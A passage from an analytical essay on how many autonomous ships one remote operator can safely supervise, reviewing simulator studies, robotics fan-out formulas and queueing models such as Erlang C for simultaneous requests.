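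The published summary gives the direction of the effect but not its size. That leaves a lot open, since a response two seconds slower and a doubling of collisions would both count as worse performance. The number of participants gives a rough idea of how large an effect the experiment could detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $d$ between two groups, when people within each group vary with a standard deviation of $s$, researchers need about

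$$n = \frac{16\,s^2}{d^2}$$

people in each group. If half of the 32 participants had one ship and half had three, $n$ is 16 and the smallest difference they could reliably detect is one standard deviation. The average operator with three ships would have to do worse than about 84% of operators with one. An effect that shows up in an experiment of this size is therefore probably large, unless chance has exaggerated it.

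Five conditions with two settings each make 32 combinations, the same as the number of participants, so there may have been only one person for each combination. This design is efficient because every participant contributes to all five comparisons, but it makes it hard to study interactions, in which the effect of one condition depends on another. Suppose, with invented figures, that going from one ship to three raises the failure rate from 10% to 30% among navigators but only from 10% to 15% among gamers. The interaction would be the difference between the 20-point and 5-point increases, or 15 percentage points. With 32 people, an interaction has to be about twice as large as the effect of a single condition to have the same chance of detection.

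This may explain why two accounts of the experiment differ. In a preprint with the same title, Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023) reported that background mattered in combination with the number of ships and decision support, in favour of gamers. They also reported that the length of monitoring affected performance in combination with time pressure. The summary of the journal article includes neither claim. Five conditions give five simple effects and ten pairs, or 15 possible tests. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, there would be a 54% chance that at least one was significant at the usual 5% level. The gamers' advantage could be real, but it is too uncertain to justify staffing a ROC with gamers.

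The preprint and the article both report that supervising three ships reduced performance, but they describe the same experiment, so they count as one finding. Veitch's doctoral thesis, *Designing for Land-based Control of Autonomous Vessels* (2023), includes the preprint as its fourth paper, so it describes the same experiment too.

*Cognitive Workload when Novices and Experts Supervise Autonomous Ships* (Kaarstad, Braseth and colleagues, 2023) reports on two simulator exercises, again with gamers and navigators. Workload was higher with three ships than with one, although the summary gives no scores. Display design also affected how well navigators understood the situation, and some designs were particularly hard for novices. Whether an operator can manage a third ship may therefore depend on the display.

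These results may not be independent of Veitch's either. Kaarstad and colleagues work at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology and Kongsberg Maritime. Both organizations were partners in a project called Land-based Operation of Autonomous Ships with the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, where Veitch wrote his thesis. The two papers also compare the same numbers of ships and the same kinds of people. If the papers share participants, they would still be useful together because one measured performance and the other workload, but the second would not independently confirm the first.

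### One, three or six ships

Only one experiment included both a single ship and MUNIN's six. In *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, a master's thesis written at MARIN, Arholm (2019) divided 13 men into groups that supervised one, three or six ships. The men included students, current and former mariners, and vessel traffic operators, who monitor shipping from shore. After a 30-minute briefing and 20 minutes of practice, each participant completed four 30-minute sessions with simulated cargo ships off the Netherlands and Barcelona.

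Nothing went wrong in the first session, which was meant to build trust in the automation. The other three came in random order, with one planned incident in each:

- A ship approached head-on and broke the collision regulations by passing on the wrong side. The operator had to notice the mistake and steer clear.
- A fishing vessel appeared suddenly on the chart, close to one of the autonomous ships, because it had just switched on its identification signal.
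- A rudder failed and a ship began to drift off course. The operator had to notice a red status light and call an engineer.

Arholm based the desk on MUNIN's, with a panel showing the status of each ship and a separate window for taking control. He deliberately left out audible alarms and pop-up messages so that operators wouldn't rely on them too much. These are the average results:

| Result | 1 ship | 3 ships | 6 ships |
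|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (1 to 5) | 1.80 | 2.58 | 2.66 |
| Self-rated awareness (1 to 5, higher is worse) | 1.82 | 2.55 | 2.61 |
| Reaction time (seconds) | 37 | 25 | 52 |
| Closest distance to the ship breaking the rules (nautical miles) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Closest distance to the fishing vessel (nautical miles) | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Closest distance after the rudder failure (nautical miles) | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.35 |

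Workload and self-rated awareness differed significantly between the groups, but reaction time and passing distance did not. When Arholm compared the groups in pairs, only the difference between one ship and six was significant, so his conclusion that the system failed to support awareness for more than one ship goes a little too far.

The awareness scores also add less evidence than they seem to. Arholm took the questions from the SART questionnaire and meant to leave out those about workload, but the remaining four asked how complicated the session was, how much mental capacity and time participants had, and whether they could concentrate on other ships during the incident. None asked whether participants understood what was happening. This probably explains why the awareness and workload ratings were so closely correlated (0.94). The question about other ships also meant something different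 to participants responsible for only one ship.

Self-rated awareness was related to how well participants thought they had performed, but not significantly to how far they kept from other ships. Reaction time was a more useful measure because, in the fishing-vessel scenario, participants who reacted sooner kept a greater distance. Arholm had also planned to measure awareness objectively with eye tracking, but the recordings varied too little in some respects and were incomplete in others.

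### What groups of four or five can show

The groups with one and three ships had only four people each, and the group with six had five. One unusually calm or slow person can shift the average of a group that small considerably. The participants ranged in age from 21 to 72, and Arholm chose them to cover a wide range of experience. This variety was good for collecting ideas about the display but made the groups harder to compare.

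Reaction time shows the problem. Because an eye-tracking recording was lost, the six-ship group had only four usable results. Operators with six ships took 14.7 seconds longer on average than those with one. The standard deviations were 33.65 and 20.89 seconds, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference is

$$14.7 \pm 2.45\sqrt{\frac{33.65^2}{4} + \frac{20.89^2}{4}} = 14.7 \pm 48.5 \text{ seconds}.$$

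Supervising six ships could have made operators anywhere from 34 seconds faster to 63 seconds slower. At 12 knots, a ship travels about 390 metres in 63 seconds, almost twice the average distance at which operators with one ship passed the fishing vessel. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that supervising six ships is as safe as supervising one. By the formula given earlier, detecting a real difference of 14.7 seconds would take about 58 people in each group.

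The workload results are more convincing because the difference was large compared with the variation between people. The interval for the increase from one ship to six runs from about 0.2 to 1.5 points on a five-point scale, so even the lower end is a small increase.

Average workload rose by 0.78 points from one ship to three and by only 0.08 points from three to six, but the data can't establish that workload levels off after three ships, which would support assigning six. The interval for the second increase runs from about −0.6 to +0.7, so going from three ships to six could have added nearly as much workload as going from one to three. The first increase narrowly missed significance, but that doesn't show that the third ship was harmless.

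The difficulty of the incidents also made it harder to see an effect on performance. Most participants had a collision or grounding in the fishing-vessel scenario, so it was already hard before adding more ships. The ship that broke the rules was visible from the start, and participants took only 16 seconds on average to react to it. An incident that nearly everyone handles well, or nearly everyone handles badly, can't show much about the effect of extra ships. A better test would use incidents that operators with one ship manage perhaps 80% of the time, so that performance has room to fall.

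I would follow up the fishing-vessel result first, though it isn't conclusive. The average passing distance fell from about 200 metres with one ship to about 40 metres with six. This incident required the fastest response, and Veitch and colleagues also found worse performance with three ships under short deadlines. However, participants could change their ships' routes, so Arholm sometimes had to adjust the scenario while it was running. As a result, the two vessels did not always start the same distance apart.

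### Taking control of the wrong ship

Arholm's thesis reports that several participants took control of the wrong ship, a mistake that an operator with one ship can't make. When a participant selected a ship on the status panel, the radar and conning display changed to that ship, but the participant had to change the control window separately. Several forgot, which caused at least one grounding. Arholm calls this "ship confusion". Seven participants, nearly all of whom had more than one ship, raised the problem. One of them said, "One-click should change all of them, so you don't forget."

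Participants also lost track of which ships were under automatic control. Three let a ship go off course because they had forgotten, or hadn't realised, that it was under manual control. Twice in the six-ship group, a participant took manual control to slow a ship down, went to check the others, and returned to find it aground. Both groundings happened in the session with no planned incident, so the operators had created the emergencies themselves. Six participants asked for a way to change a ship's speed without taking it off its automatic route, which would probably have prevented these groundings.

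Every participant supervising more than one ship spent too long on a single ship at some point and left the others unsupervised. This led to many collisions and groundings, especially in the fishing-vessel scenario. One participant with six ships suggested prompting operators when they haven't checked a ship for a certain time. TNO's continuous risk assessment would serve a similar purpose.

*Proposed method for analysis of eye tracking data from unmanned ship operation* (Høstmark, Strømmen and colleagues, 2023) reports the same narrowing of attention with three ships. Eight trained navigators, four of them working as vessel traffic operators, watched simulated cargo ships cross the Oslo fjord between Moss and Horten. The crossing took about 12 minutes in haze, with ferries, larger ships and leisure craft nearby. The participants had a large map in front of them, a wider map on the left and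 video from the ships on the right.

Six of the eight eye-tracking recordings were usable. Five of those six participants looked at the maps 60–90% of the time, which fits the same project's earlier finding that people prefer a view from above when supervising more than one ship. When a leisure craft came onto a collision course with one of the ships, ASKO 2, the four participants with usable recordings of the encounter looked at the video more, although the leisure craft wasn't visible on it. Høstmark and colleagues suggest that this could be attention tunnelling, in which a person concentrates on one thing and misses others.

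The scenario included a good test of whether this mattered. About a minute after the leisure craft turned away, another ship, ASKO 1, hit the dock at Moss at 10 knots because it had failed to slow down. An operator who was still thinking about the leisure craft had about 290 metres in which to notice that ASKO 1 wasn't slowing down. Høstmark and colleagues don't report how many participants noticed. Participants also couldn't prevent the collision, because the researchers had recorded the scenario in advance. They could only say what they would have done.

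Høstmark and colleagues also had nobody supervise a single ship, so the recordings don't show that two extra ships caused the narrowing. People may concentrate on a collision course just as intensely with one ship, but an operator with three leaves the other two unattended while doing so. Participants completed the NASA-TLX questionnaire, but Høstmark and colleagues planned a separate publication for the findings about supervising several ships. The paper by Kaarstad and colleagues shares all four authors with this one and also covers navigators with three ships, so one of its two exercises may well be the same one.

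### Three ships in calm weather, five in a storm

In *EEG Based Workload and Stress Assessment During Remote Ship Operations* (2022), Kari, Gausdal and Steinert compared three ships with five. The three participants, all men, worked in the maritime industry but were not expert simulator users. Each monitored container ships for 10–15 minutes under easy and difficult conditions while electrodes recorded his brain activity.

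All three rated the difficult scenario as more work, with scores rising from 3.2 to 18.5, from 7.5 to 11.9, and from 5.2 to 16.6. Kari and colleagues describe ratings from 1 to 7 and the usual weighted average, which could never exceed 7. They must have used a different scale or calculation, so the scores are hard to compare with other studies and only the direction of the change is reliable. They also call a workload difference significant but report a p-value of 0.15. Their other figures imply about 0.015, which suggests a misplaced decimal point.

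They conclude that supervising more ships increased stress, but the experiment can't support this. The difficult scenario had two more ships, at least 15 other vessels instead of at least five, and a harder route. It also took place at night in poor visibility and strong wind, with radio calls and two risks of an accident. Every participant with five ships faced all of these at once, so a rise in workload or brain activity could have come from any of them. Yoshida and colleagues found that a foggy, crowded channel could raise workload sharply with only one ship, so it is quite possible that the conditions accounted for most of the increase.

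A fairer test would use four scenarios, with three and five ships in both calm and rough weather. That would show the effect of adding two ships in each kind of weather, and whether the extra ships add more difficulty when the weather is rough. A ROC needs to know whether they do to decide when to reduce the number of ships per operator.

MARIN has since built a much more elaborate simulation, in which 12 naval professionals operated a future frigate and four uncrewed vessels over two days. They worked from several connected locations and tried two ways of organising the work. Exercises like this could help test a shared fleet, but they can't show how many ships one person can supervise, because a whole team does the work.

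### How the experiments compare

| Experiment | Participants | Ships per person | Result with more ships | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veitch and colleagues | 32 gamers and navigators | 1 or 3 | Worse performance | Deadlines of 20 or 60 seconds, and only two interventions each |
| Kaarstad and colleagues | Gamers and navigators, in two exercises | 1 or 3 | Higher workload | Possible overlap with the other Norwegian experiments |
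| Arholm | 13 mariners, students and traffic operators | 1, 3 or 6 | Higher workload and worse self-rated awareness, but no significant change in reaction time or passing distance | Groups of four or five, with a poor display |
| Kari and colleagues | 3 maritime workers | 3 or 5 | Higher workload | Weather, traffic and route changed too |
| Høstmark and colleagues | 8 navigators, including traffic operators | 3 | No comparison | Participants could not intervene |

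None of these experiments had one person supervise more than six ships, and only Arholm's used more than five. More recent work has relied on the same narrow range. In December 2025, *Foundation models on the bridge* still cited worse performance with three vessels as evidence of the limits of supervision.

### From half an hour to a full watch

The experiments give fairly good evidence that supervising three or more ships feels like more work than supervising one. Operators probably also perform somewhat worse with three ships than with one when they have a minute or less to act. Neither finding establishes how many ships one operator can safely supervise, because an operator can work harder and perform slightly worse while still meeting every deadline.

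Arholm's participants also disagreed about how many ships one operator could safely supervise. Their answers ranged from two to more than ten. Four was the most common answer, but only three people gave it. Those who had supervised six ships generally suggested fewer than six, but they had supervised them for only two hours, using a display on which it took eight clicks to find out how closely two ships would pass.

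Better equipment and training could make higher ratios manageable. Arholm's status panel was in the bottom corner of a side screen, and most participants were late to notice when it turned red, much as MUNIN's participants had predicted for silent alarms. The operators also didn't trust the automation much. Although Arholm had told them that the ships would keep one nautical mile from other vessels, only two waited long enough in the head-on encounter to let the ship act. Some almost tried to steer every ship by remote control, which would make even two ships very difficult to handle. After a few months of seeing the automation work, they might have intervened less and had more time for the other ships, but they might also have come to trust it too much.

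Other features of the experiments probably made the work easier than it would be in a ROC. Most of Arholm's participants thought the traffic was too light. More importantly, his operators faced one planned incident per session whether they had one ship or six, and Veitch's participants all had one handover and one takeover. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of watching more ships. But in service, six similar ships would produce about six times as many requests for help as one, so the difference in workload could be much larger than in the simulator.

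Operators also spent little time at the desk in these experiments. The five operators who supervised six ships in Arholm's experiment completed ten hours between them, little more than one eight-hour watch. Høstmark's eight participants spent less than two hours in total watching three ships. No operator in either experiment had to work through a night, hand over to a colleague at the end of a shift or return the next day.

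A trial that could support a particular ratio would need trained operators to work full watches with different numbers of ships, in random order, while researchers counted missed deadlines. Having the same people try each ratio would remove much of the variation that obscured Arholm's results. The trial would still be large, because showing a failure rate below 1% would take about 300 successes for each ratio, which means at least 100 watches with three staged incidents each.

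## Calculating how many ships one person can serve

Testing a single ratio properly could take 100 watches or more, so a company can't test every ratio it might want to use. A formula from robotics gives a quicker estimate of the largest number of machines one person can serve. It uses two durations that researchers can, in principle, measure with a single machine.

### Interaction time and neglect time

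Interaction time ($IT$) is how long an operator must spend on one ship before it is safe to leave it again. Neglect time ($NT$) is how long the operator can then stay away before the ship's performance falls below an acceptable level. During one ship's neglect time, the operator can serve $NT/IT$ others. Adding the first ship gives the fan-out, the calculated maximum number of machines one operator can serve:

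$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1.$$

Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and Jacob Crandall developed this idea with colleagues at Brigham Young University. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* starts from the share of a person's time that one robot demands, $IT/(IT+NT)$. Fan-out is the inverse of that share, so an operator can serve four robots if each takes up a quarter of the operator's time. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, by Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), counts how many interactions fit into one neglect time, which gives the same result. Together, the two times are called a robot's neglect tolerance in that paper.

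Suppose a ship on the open ocean needs a five-minute check and the operator can then leave it for 55 minutes. One operator can then serve at most $55/5 + 1 = 12$ ships. Both times are based on MUNIN's planned monitoring schedule, in which six ships take up half of the operator's time, so the result is no more reliable than that plan.

On a port approach, the ship might need 20 minutes of attention for every 10 minutes that the operator can leave it alone. The operator can then supervise at most $10/20 + 1 = 1.5$ ships, which in practice means one.

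The formula assumes that all the ships are alike. For a mixed group, Crandall and colleagues check whether the operator can leave each machine for long enough to serve all the others. For every ship $i$,

$$NT_i \ge \sum_{j \ne i} IT_j.$$

An operator with one ship approaching port and two on the ocean just passes the test, because checking both ocean ships takes ten minutes and the first ship can wait that long. Adding a third ocean ship would fail it. The test is stricter than necessary, since the port approach leaves two ten-minute gaps an hour and an ocean ship doesn't need a check in both. The operator could use those gaps to check four ocean ships once each. But that schedule leaves no spare time, so I would trust the stricter limit of two ocean ships.

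### Robots in mazes

Crandall and colleagues measured neglect tolerance with 40 students who guided simulated robots through mazes. The students steered with a joystick, told the robot what to do at the next junction, or set a series of waypoints. To make them neglect a robot for a fixed time, the researchers gave them a second robot to drive or two-digit sums to solve. After 30 seconds of neglect, a robot following waypoints still worked at about 40% of its capacity, while robots under the other two methods had almost stopped making progress. This supports Porathe's suggestion that operators ashore should drag a waypoint on the chart instead of steering by hand.

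The researchers then tested whether such measurements could predict how well one person would manage three robots. They measured neglect tolerance with 13 people, predicted how long a three-robot team would take to collect nine targets, and compared the predictions with the results of 24 other people. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex mazes with the less capable robots, people finished sooner than predicted because they stationed robots in different areas and ignored any robot with no target nearby. A remote operator can't do this with ships, because each ship has its own destination and needs to stay safe on the way there. Everyone had three robots, so the experiment did not test the maximum number one person could manage.

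Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, measured the ceiling more directly. In each of their competitions, eight people raced to find ten targets in a simulated maze, with cash prizes to keep them motivated. Each person had 18 robots, far more than anyone could use, and the researchers counted how many were active on average:

| Type of robot | Active robots, 35% obstacles | Active robots, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
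| Stops at an obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off and tries again | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a way around | 5.1 | 9.1 |

The number rose with better automation and fell in a more crowded maze. A low-resolution screen that required scrolling reduced the number of planning robots people kept active from 5.1 to four. In another competition, making the bouncing robots five times as fast reduced the number active from 4.4 to 1.6. A ROC could likewise gain time by slowing a ship down before a busy strait, though the ship would arrive later.

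These numbers are upper limits on useful work, not the number of ships one person can safely supervise. A person who kept 5.1 of the 18 robots active left about 13 idle. An idle robot in a maze only wastes time, but 13 ships waiting for instructions could drift into danger.

### Ships that wait for the operator

The basic formula also assumes that the operator attends to each machine as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time ($WT$) to interaction time:

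$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1.$$

In the illustrative ocean case, five minutes of waiting, as long as the check itself, cuts the ceiling from 12 ships to $55/(5+5) + 1 = 6.5$.

Cummings and Mitchell separate two kinds of waiting. A ship may wait in a queue because the operator is busy with another ship, or it may wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Reducing queues requires fewer ships, faster solutions or a second operator. These changes do little for unnoticed problems, which require a better display or alarm.

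To measure both, they had 12 people supervise four simulated drones on a mission to attack ground targets. Most were serving officers or officer cadets, and nine had flown aircraft. Each person completed one 30-minute session with seven changes of plan and another with 13. Each person used one of four levels of computer support, with three people at each level. The levels ranged from a table of times to a system that armed and fired weapons unless the operator stopped it within 30 seconds.

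The average wait was 35 seconds in a queue and 264 seconds for unnoticed problems. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one, even with the time operators spent working out solutions included in the total. If the same is true in a ROC, helping operators notice problems could increase the number of ships each can serve more than helping them solve problems faster.

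Including waiting time lowered the predicted maximum by 36% to 67%, depending on the computer support. The reduction was 36% even with the most automated system, because operators still failed to notice some problems. Another system warned of busy periods and recommended schedule changes to avoid them. Surprisingly, its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed help. A remote ship operator using a route-planning tool could make the same mistake.

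The comparison between prediction and performance is weaker than these percentages suggest. Everyone had four drones, so the experiment couldn't show at what number operators began to fail. The main evidence is that the people with schedule advice struggled with four drones, which the revised formula reflected and the original did not. Only three people used each system, so one poor operator could have caused much of the difference. Cummings and Mitchell explicitly say that the revised formula gives an upper limit, not an accurate prediction of how many vehicles a person could control.

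They may also have overcounted unnoticed problems. They recorded one whenever a drone needed attention and the operator was inactive, judging activity mainly from mouse clicks. An operator who had noticed the problem and was thinking before clicking would look the same as one who had missed it.

I would also be careful about adding the two kinds of waiting together. When a ship waits in a queue, the operator is working on another ship, and the formula already counts that work as interaction time. Counting it again makes the maximum number of ships lower than the operator's time alone would require. This is a reasonable safety precaution, but it confuses how much an operator can do with how long a ship can wait.

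Waiting also depends on the number of ships. Suppose ships wait five minutes on average when an operator has six, but only two minutes when the operator has three. The formula gives a ceiling of 6.5 from the first measurement and 8.9 from the second, although nothing about the ships or the operator has changed. A company that has measured waiting with three ships can't use that measurement to justify eight. It needs to measure again with each added ship, as Massterly's gradual approach would allow.

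### Which assumptions matter most

An operator supervising the maximum number of ships has no free time. With $n$ identical ships, utilisation is $n/FO$ if there is no waiting, so 12 ships in the ocean example mean 100%. Even the disputed 70% limit would allow only eight. In a computer simulation of several people controlling robots, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo also found evidence that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity. Planners should therefore keep the number of ships per operator well below the fan-out.

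The formula also uses a fixed interaction time, but interaction time probably grows with the number of ships. Olsen and Wood divide it into four parts: deciding which robot needs attention, recalling that robot's situation, solving the problem and giving the command. Adding ships should lengthen at least the first part. If, for illustration, each check takes five minutes plus 15 seconds for every other ship in the group, the ceiling falls from 12 ships to eight. With nine ships, checking the other eight would take one minute longer than the neglect time.

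Olsen and Wood's experiments give some support to this growth. They could not time people's thinking directly, so they calculated the effort per interaction by dividing the average time a robot stayed active by the average number of active robots. For bouncing robots at different speeds, the effort rose by about 40% as the number active went from 1.6 to 4.4. But the planning robots, which had the highest numbers active, needed no more effort than the others. They may have solved enough problems by themselves to make up for the extra monitoring.

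Switching between ships also takes time. Crandall and colleagues found that when an operator returned to a robot, its performance didn't begin to recover immediately and could keep falling in the meantime. Interaction time includes this delay if researchers measure it from the moment the operator turns to the robot. If they measure it from the first command, they will underestimate interaction time and overestimate how many ships one person can serve. Cummings and Mitchell couldn't separate the delay from the rest of the work, because mouse movements don't show when a person has understood the new problem.

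Demand is also less steady than the averages imply, since two ships can need help at the same moment even if the operator has time for both within the hour. The averages can change quickly too. If fog doubles each check in the ocean example to ten minutes and shortens neglect time to 20 minutes, the ceiling drops from 12 ships to three. An operator who was comfortable with six would then have twice as many ships as the formula allows.

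### How long can an operator leave a ship?

Neglect time is the hardest part of the calculation to measure for a ship. Researchers can watch a neglected robot in a maze slow down or stop within seconds, and they can repeat the test many times. An autonomous ship may sail well for weeks with nobody watching, then collide with a fishing vessel that its sensors missed. Researchers can't tell beforehand from the ship's average speed or fuel use that the operator has stayed away too long.

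The ceiling therefore depends on what the operator has to catch. Suppose the automation sometimes misses an approaching vessel, and the operator has ten minutes to act once the danger arises. If the operator relies only on hourly checks with 55-minute gaps, the next check will come too late for any danger that arises in the first 45 minutes of a gap. These make up 82% of the dangers that arise between checks. To catch them all, the operator has to return within ten minutes, which reduces the ceiling from 12 ships to $10/5 + 1 = 3$.

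The case for 12 ships thus depends on the automation recognising trouble and alerting the operator. If it always does so in time, an operator may be able to leave a ship unchecked for much longer than 55 minutes. Otherwise, the rate at which it misses dangers matters more than the time between checks.

That rate is difficult to measure at sea. If one missed danger arises in every 10,000 hours, observing ten would take 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years of continuous sailing by one ship. Comparing different gaps between checks would take that many hours for each gap, and no company could let its ships collide for the sake of the measurement. Researchers can instead use near misses, passing distances or staged failures in a simulator, but they then have to show how these measures relate to collisions, and the staged failures have to resemble the ones that the real automation misses.

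Recording how often operators choose to look at each ship is much easier, but it would show how much they trust the automation, which could be too little or too much, rather than how long the ship can manage without them. Olsen and Wood first estimated neglect time by placing a robot at random in a maze and timing how long it made progress. The estimates were consistently too high, because people stepped in early when they saw a dead end ahead or didn't trust the robot. Olsen and Wood then measured how long robots stayed active in actual use, which fitted their results better.

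In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) make this difference part of the calculation. They split neglect time into how long a robot can work by itself and how long the operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on how many robots one operator can manage, and the gap between that ability and the operator's estimate determines how far below the limit the actual number falls. In their study, two common older formulas overestimated how many robots people could manage, as they had predicted. The new formula was more accurate.

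A simplified example shows how an operator's trust in the automation affects the number of ships they can serve. If each ship can safely sail for 55 minutes without attention, one operator can serve at most $55/5 + 1 = 12$ ships. An operator who feels the need to check each ship after 20 minutes can serve only $20/5 + 1 = 5$. Arholm's participants, who often intervened before the automation could act, may have been in this position. An operator who thinks 90 minutes is safe would seem able to serve 19 ships, but each ship would spend 35 minutes beyond its safe limit.

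For the same reason, operators' estimates of their own capacity are poor evidence for a ratio of ships to operators. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, a 2025 drone study, people thought they could manage 7.5 drones with a program that suggested actions and 6.8 without it. The difference may reflect a real benefit or just greater confidence in the system.

A follow-up, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), used a different test environment and again found the new formula more accurate than the two older ones. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) extends the new formula to operators who command robots in groups. Group commands let one person manage more robots but make it harder to observe and direct each one. Similarly, an operator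 could slow six ships for a storm with one command, but would still need to check that the order was safe for each ship.

### From robots to ships and software

Cummings and Mitchell considered their work directly relevant to vehicles on and under the water, but applications to cargo ships are scarce. One of the closest is a military simulation from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, one operator supervises aircraft, surface craft and underwater vehicles that protect an asset from several enemies at once. This mixed fleet is more realistic than a group of identical robots. However, the numbers wouldn't apply directly to cargo ships, because the operator in the simulation has to find and attack targets, while a cargo ship operator may spend hours waiting for something to happen.

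An office worker who oversees several software agents can face a similar problem. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a person who is available only some of the time and can answer at most one question per period. An agent can ask or keep looking for the answer by itself. Asking may save the agent time but delay another agent that needs the person more. The best choice for each agent therefore depends on what the others need, which the basic fan-out formula does not include.

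In the model, an agent with more work it can do independently may ask questions sooner and take up more of the person's attention, perhaps because it can keep working while it waits for a reply. A ship that can sail safely while it waits might also send its questions early. This would give the operator more time to answer, but a ROC planner who assumed that longer neglect time always meant fewer requests would assign too many ships to each operator.

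## When several ships need help at once

An operator can have little to do on average and still face two emergencies in the same minute. The danger comes from overlapping requests, because a ship that needs help while its operator is busy has to wait. Whether six ships are too many depends on how often requests overlap and how long the waiting ship can stay safe without help.

### If requests are independent

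Suppose that each of six ships sends one request a day at a random time, and that the operator spends 20 minutes on each. These figures are illustrative, and the rate is about 40 times the one MUNIN assumed. Requests take up two hours in every 24, so utilisation is only 8%. But while the operator is helping one ship, the chance that at least one of the other five sends a request is

$$1 - e^{-5 \times 20/1440} \approx 6.7\%,$$

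where 1,440 is the number of minutes in a day. The six ships send 2,190 requests a year, so a desk with someone on watch around the clock would have about 150 overlaps.

The other request is equally likely to arrive at any point in the 20 minutes, so that ship waits about ten minutes on average. That delay is easily acceptable for an engine warning in mid-ocean, but probably too long for a close encounter, where the operator may have only ten minutes in all to respond.

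Waiting becomes much rarer if five operators share thirty such ships and whoever is free takes the next request. Call centres use a formula known as Erlang C, after the Danish engineer Agner Erlang, to calculate the chance that a caller finds everyone busy. With $c$ operators and an average of $a$ requests in progress, it is

$$P_{\text{wait}} = \frac{\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{c}{c-a}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!} + \frac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\frac{c}{c-a}}.$$

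Here $a = 30 \times 20/1440 \approx 0.42$ and $c = 5$, so the chance that a request finds all five operators busy is about 0.0075%. That would be fewer than one of the 10,950 requests a year. If each operator supervised six ships alone, the five would have more than 700 overlaps a year in total.

An owner could take this argument further and cut staff. With only two operators for all thirty ships, the chance that both are busy is 7.2%, about the same as for one operator with six ships. The formula would then seem to justify 15 ships per operator, but it depends on these assumptions:

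- Each ship's requests arrive at random, at a constant rate and independently of every other ship's.
- Handling times average 20 minutes and follow an exponential distribution, in which most requests are short and a few are very long.
- One operator is enough for each request, and any of the five can help any ship without a briefing.
- All five are at their desks and can drop routine checks at once.
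- Ships wait in the order in which they called until an operator is free.
- New requests keep arriving at the same rate, however many ships are already waiting.

The last assumption slightly overstates the risk, because a ship already waiting for help is unlikely to send another request. Most of the other assumptions understate the risk, and the independence assumption is the most likely to be badly wrong.

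### When ten ships call together

A storm can damage every ship in its path. A satellite outage can cut the link to a whole fleet, interference with satellite navigation can leave every ship in a strait without a reliable position, and a faulty update can make the same software fail on every ship that runs it. Suppose that ten of the thirty ships call for help at the same moment, when all five operators are free. The operators can help five ships immediately, and the other five have to wait.

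Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, model a support centre for driverless cars. They distinguish the chance that all operators are already busy when a batch of tasks arrives from the chance that the batch exceeds the centre's free capacity. For single requests, the two are the same. But if ten ships call five operators at once, at least one ship is certain to wait, even though the chance that all five operators were already busy remains tiny. The batches in the paper come mainly from a single car, whose request the centre splits into several tasks for different people, but the finding that batches have "a pronounced effect" on performance applies to ships too.

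The wait depends on who is responsible for the ten ships. If every request takes exactly 20 minutes, the results are:

| Arrangement | Ships helped at once | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five operators share the fleet | 5 | 10 min | 20 min |
| Fixed groups, two of the ten ships in each | 5 | 10 min | 20 min |
| Fixed groups, six ships in one and four in another | 2 | 42 min | 100 min |
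| Nine operators share the fleet | 9 | 2 min | 20 min |
| Five operators share the fleet, and all thirty ships call | 5 | 50 min | 100 min |

Giving each operator a fixed group of ships works as well as sharing the whole fleet when the affected ships are spread evenly among operators. It works much worse when one operator has all the ships in the same waters, since they may all need help at once. The drone experiments suggested giving neighbouring ships to one person to reduce coordination, so a centre that does this also needs a rule for dividing those ships among other operators when something goes wrong.

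Actual waits may be longer than these. If handling times vary as Erlang C assumes, the tenth ship in a shared fleet still waits 20 minutes on average, but it has a 13% chance of waiting more than half an hour. Requests may also take longer to handle in a storm, and if they take twice as long, the waits double.

Shared causes matter even when they are rare, and average workload barely reflects their effect. Suppose that ten ships call for help at the same time once a month, in addition to the ordinary requests. That adds 120 requests a year, about 1% of the total, and raises utilisation from 8.3% to 8.4%. But the number of ships that have to wait for an operator rises from fewer than one a year to about 60.

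### How long a ship can wait

Rødseth and colleagues' condition for leaving the controls needs another term once ships have to queue. If $W$ is the time before an operator turns to the ship, its automation has to keep it safe for longer than the wait and the response time together:

$$T_{DL} > W + T_{MR}.$$

With a 20-minute wait and a one-minute response, the ship has to manage alone for more than 21 minutes. This is easy for a ship that has lost its engine far out at sea, since it would take 33 hours to drift 100 nautical miles at three knots. But 21 minutes is too long in a close encounter that the automation can't resolve.

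The *Viking Sky* blackout falls in between. Engineers restarted the generators after about half an hour, when, by Porathe's account, the ship was ten minutes from grounding, so it had about 40 minutes in all. If the people who could fix the problem had spent the first 20 minutes on another ship, and then needed the same half an hour, they would have been ten minutes too late.

Stopping doesn't always gain time either. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) points out that a driverless car that has stopped safely may still endanger other road users until a remote operator moves it. A ship that stops in a busy channel poses the same risk to other vessels.

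These times set a limit on how many ships a centre can help after a shared failure. If each request takes $S$ minutes and every ship can wait up to $D$ minutes for an operator to start, $c$ operators can help at most

$$k_{\max} = c\left(\left\lfloor \frac{D}{S} \right\rfloor + 1\right)$$

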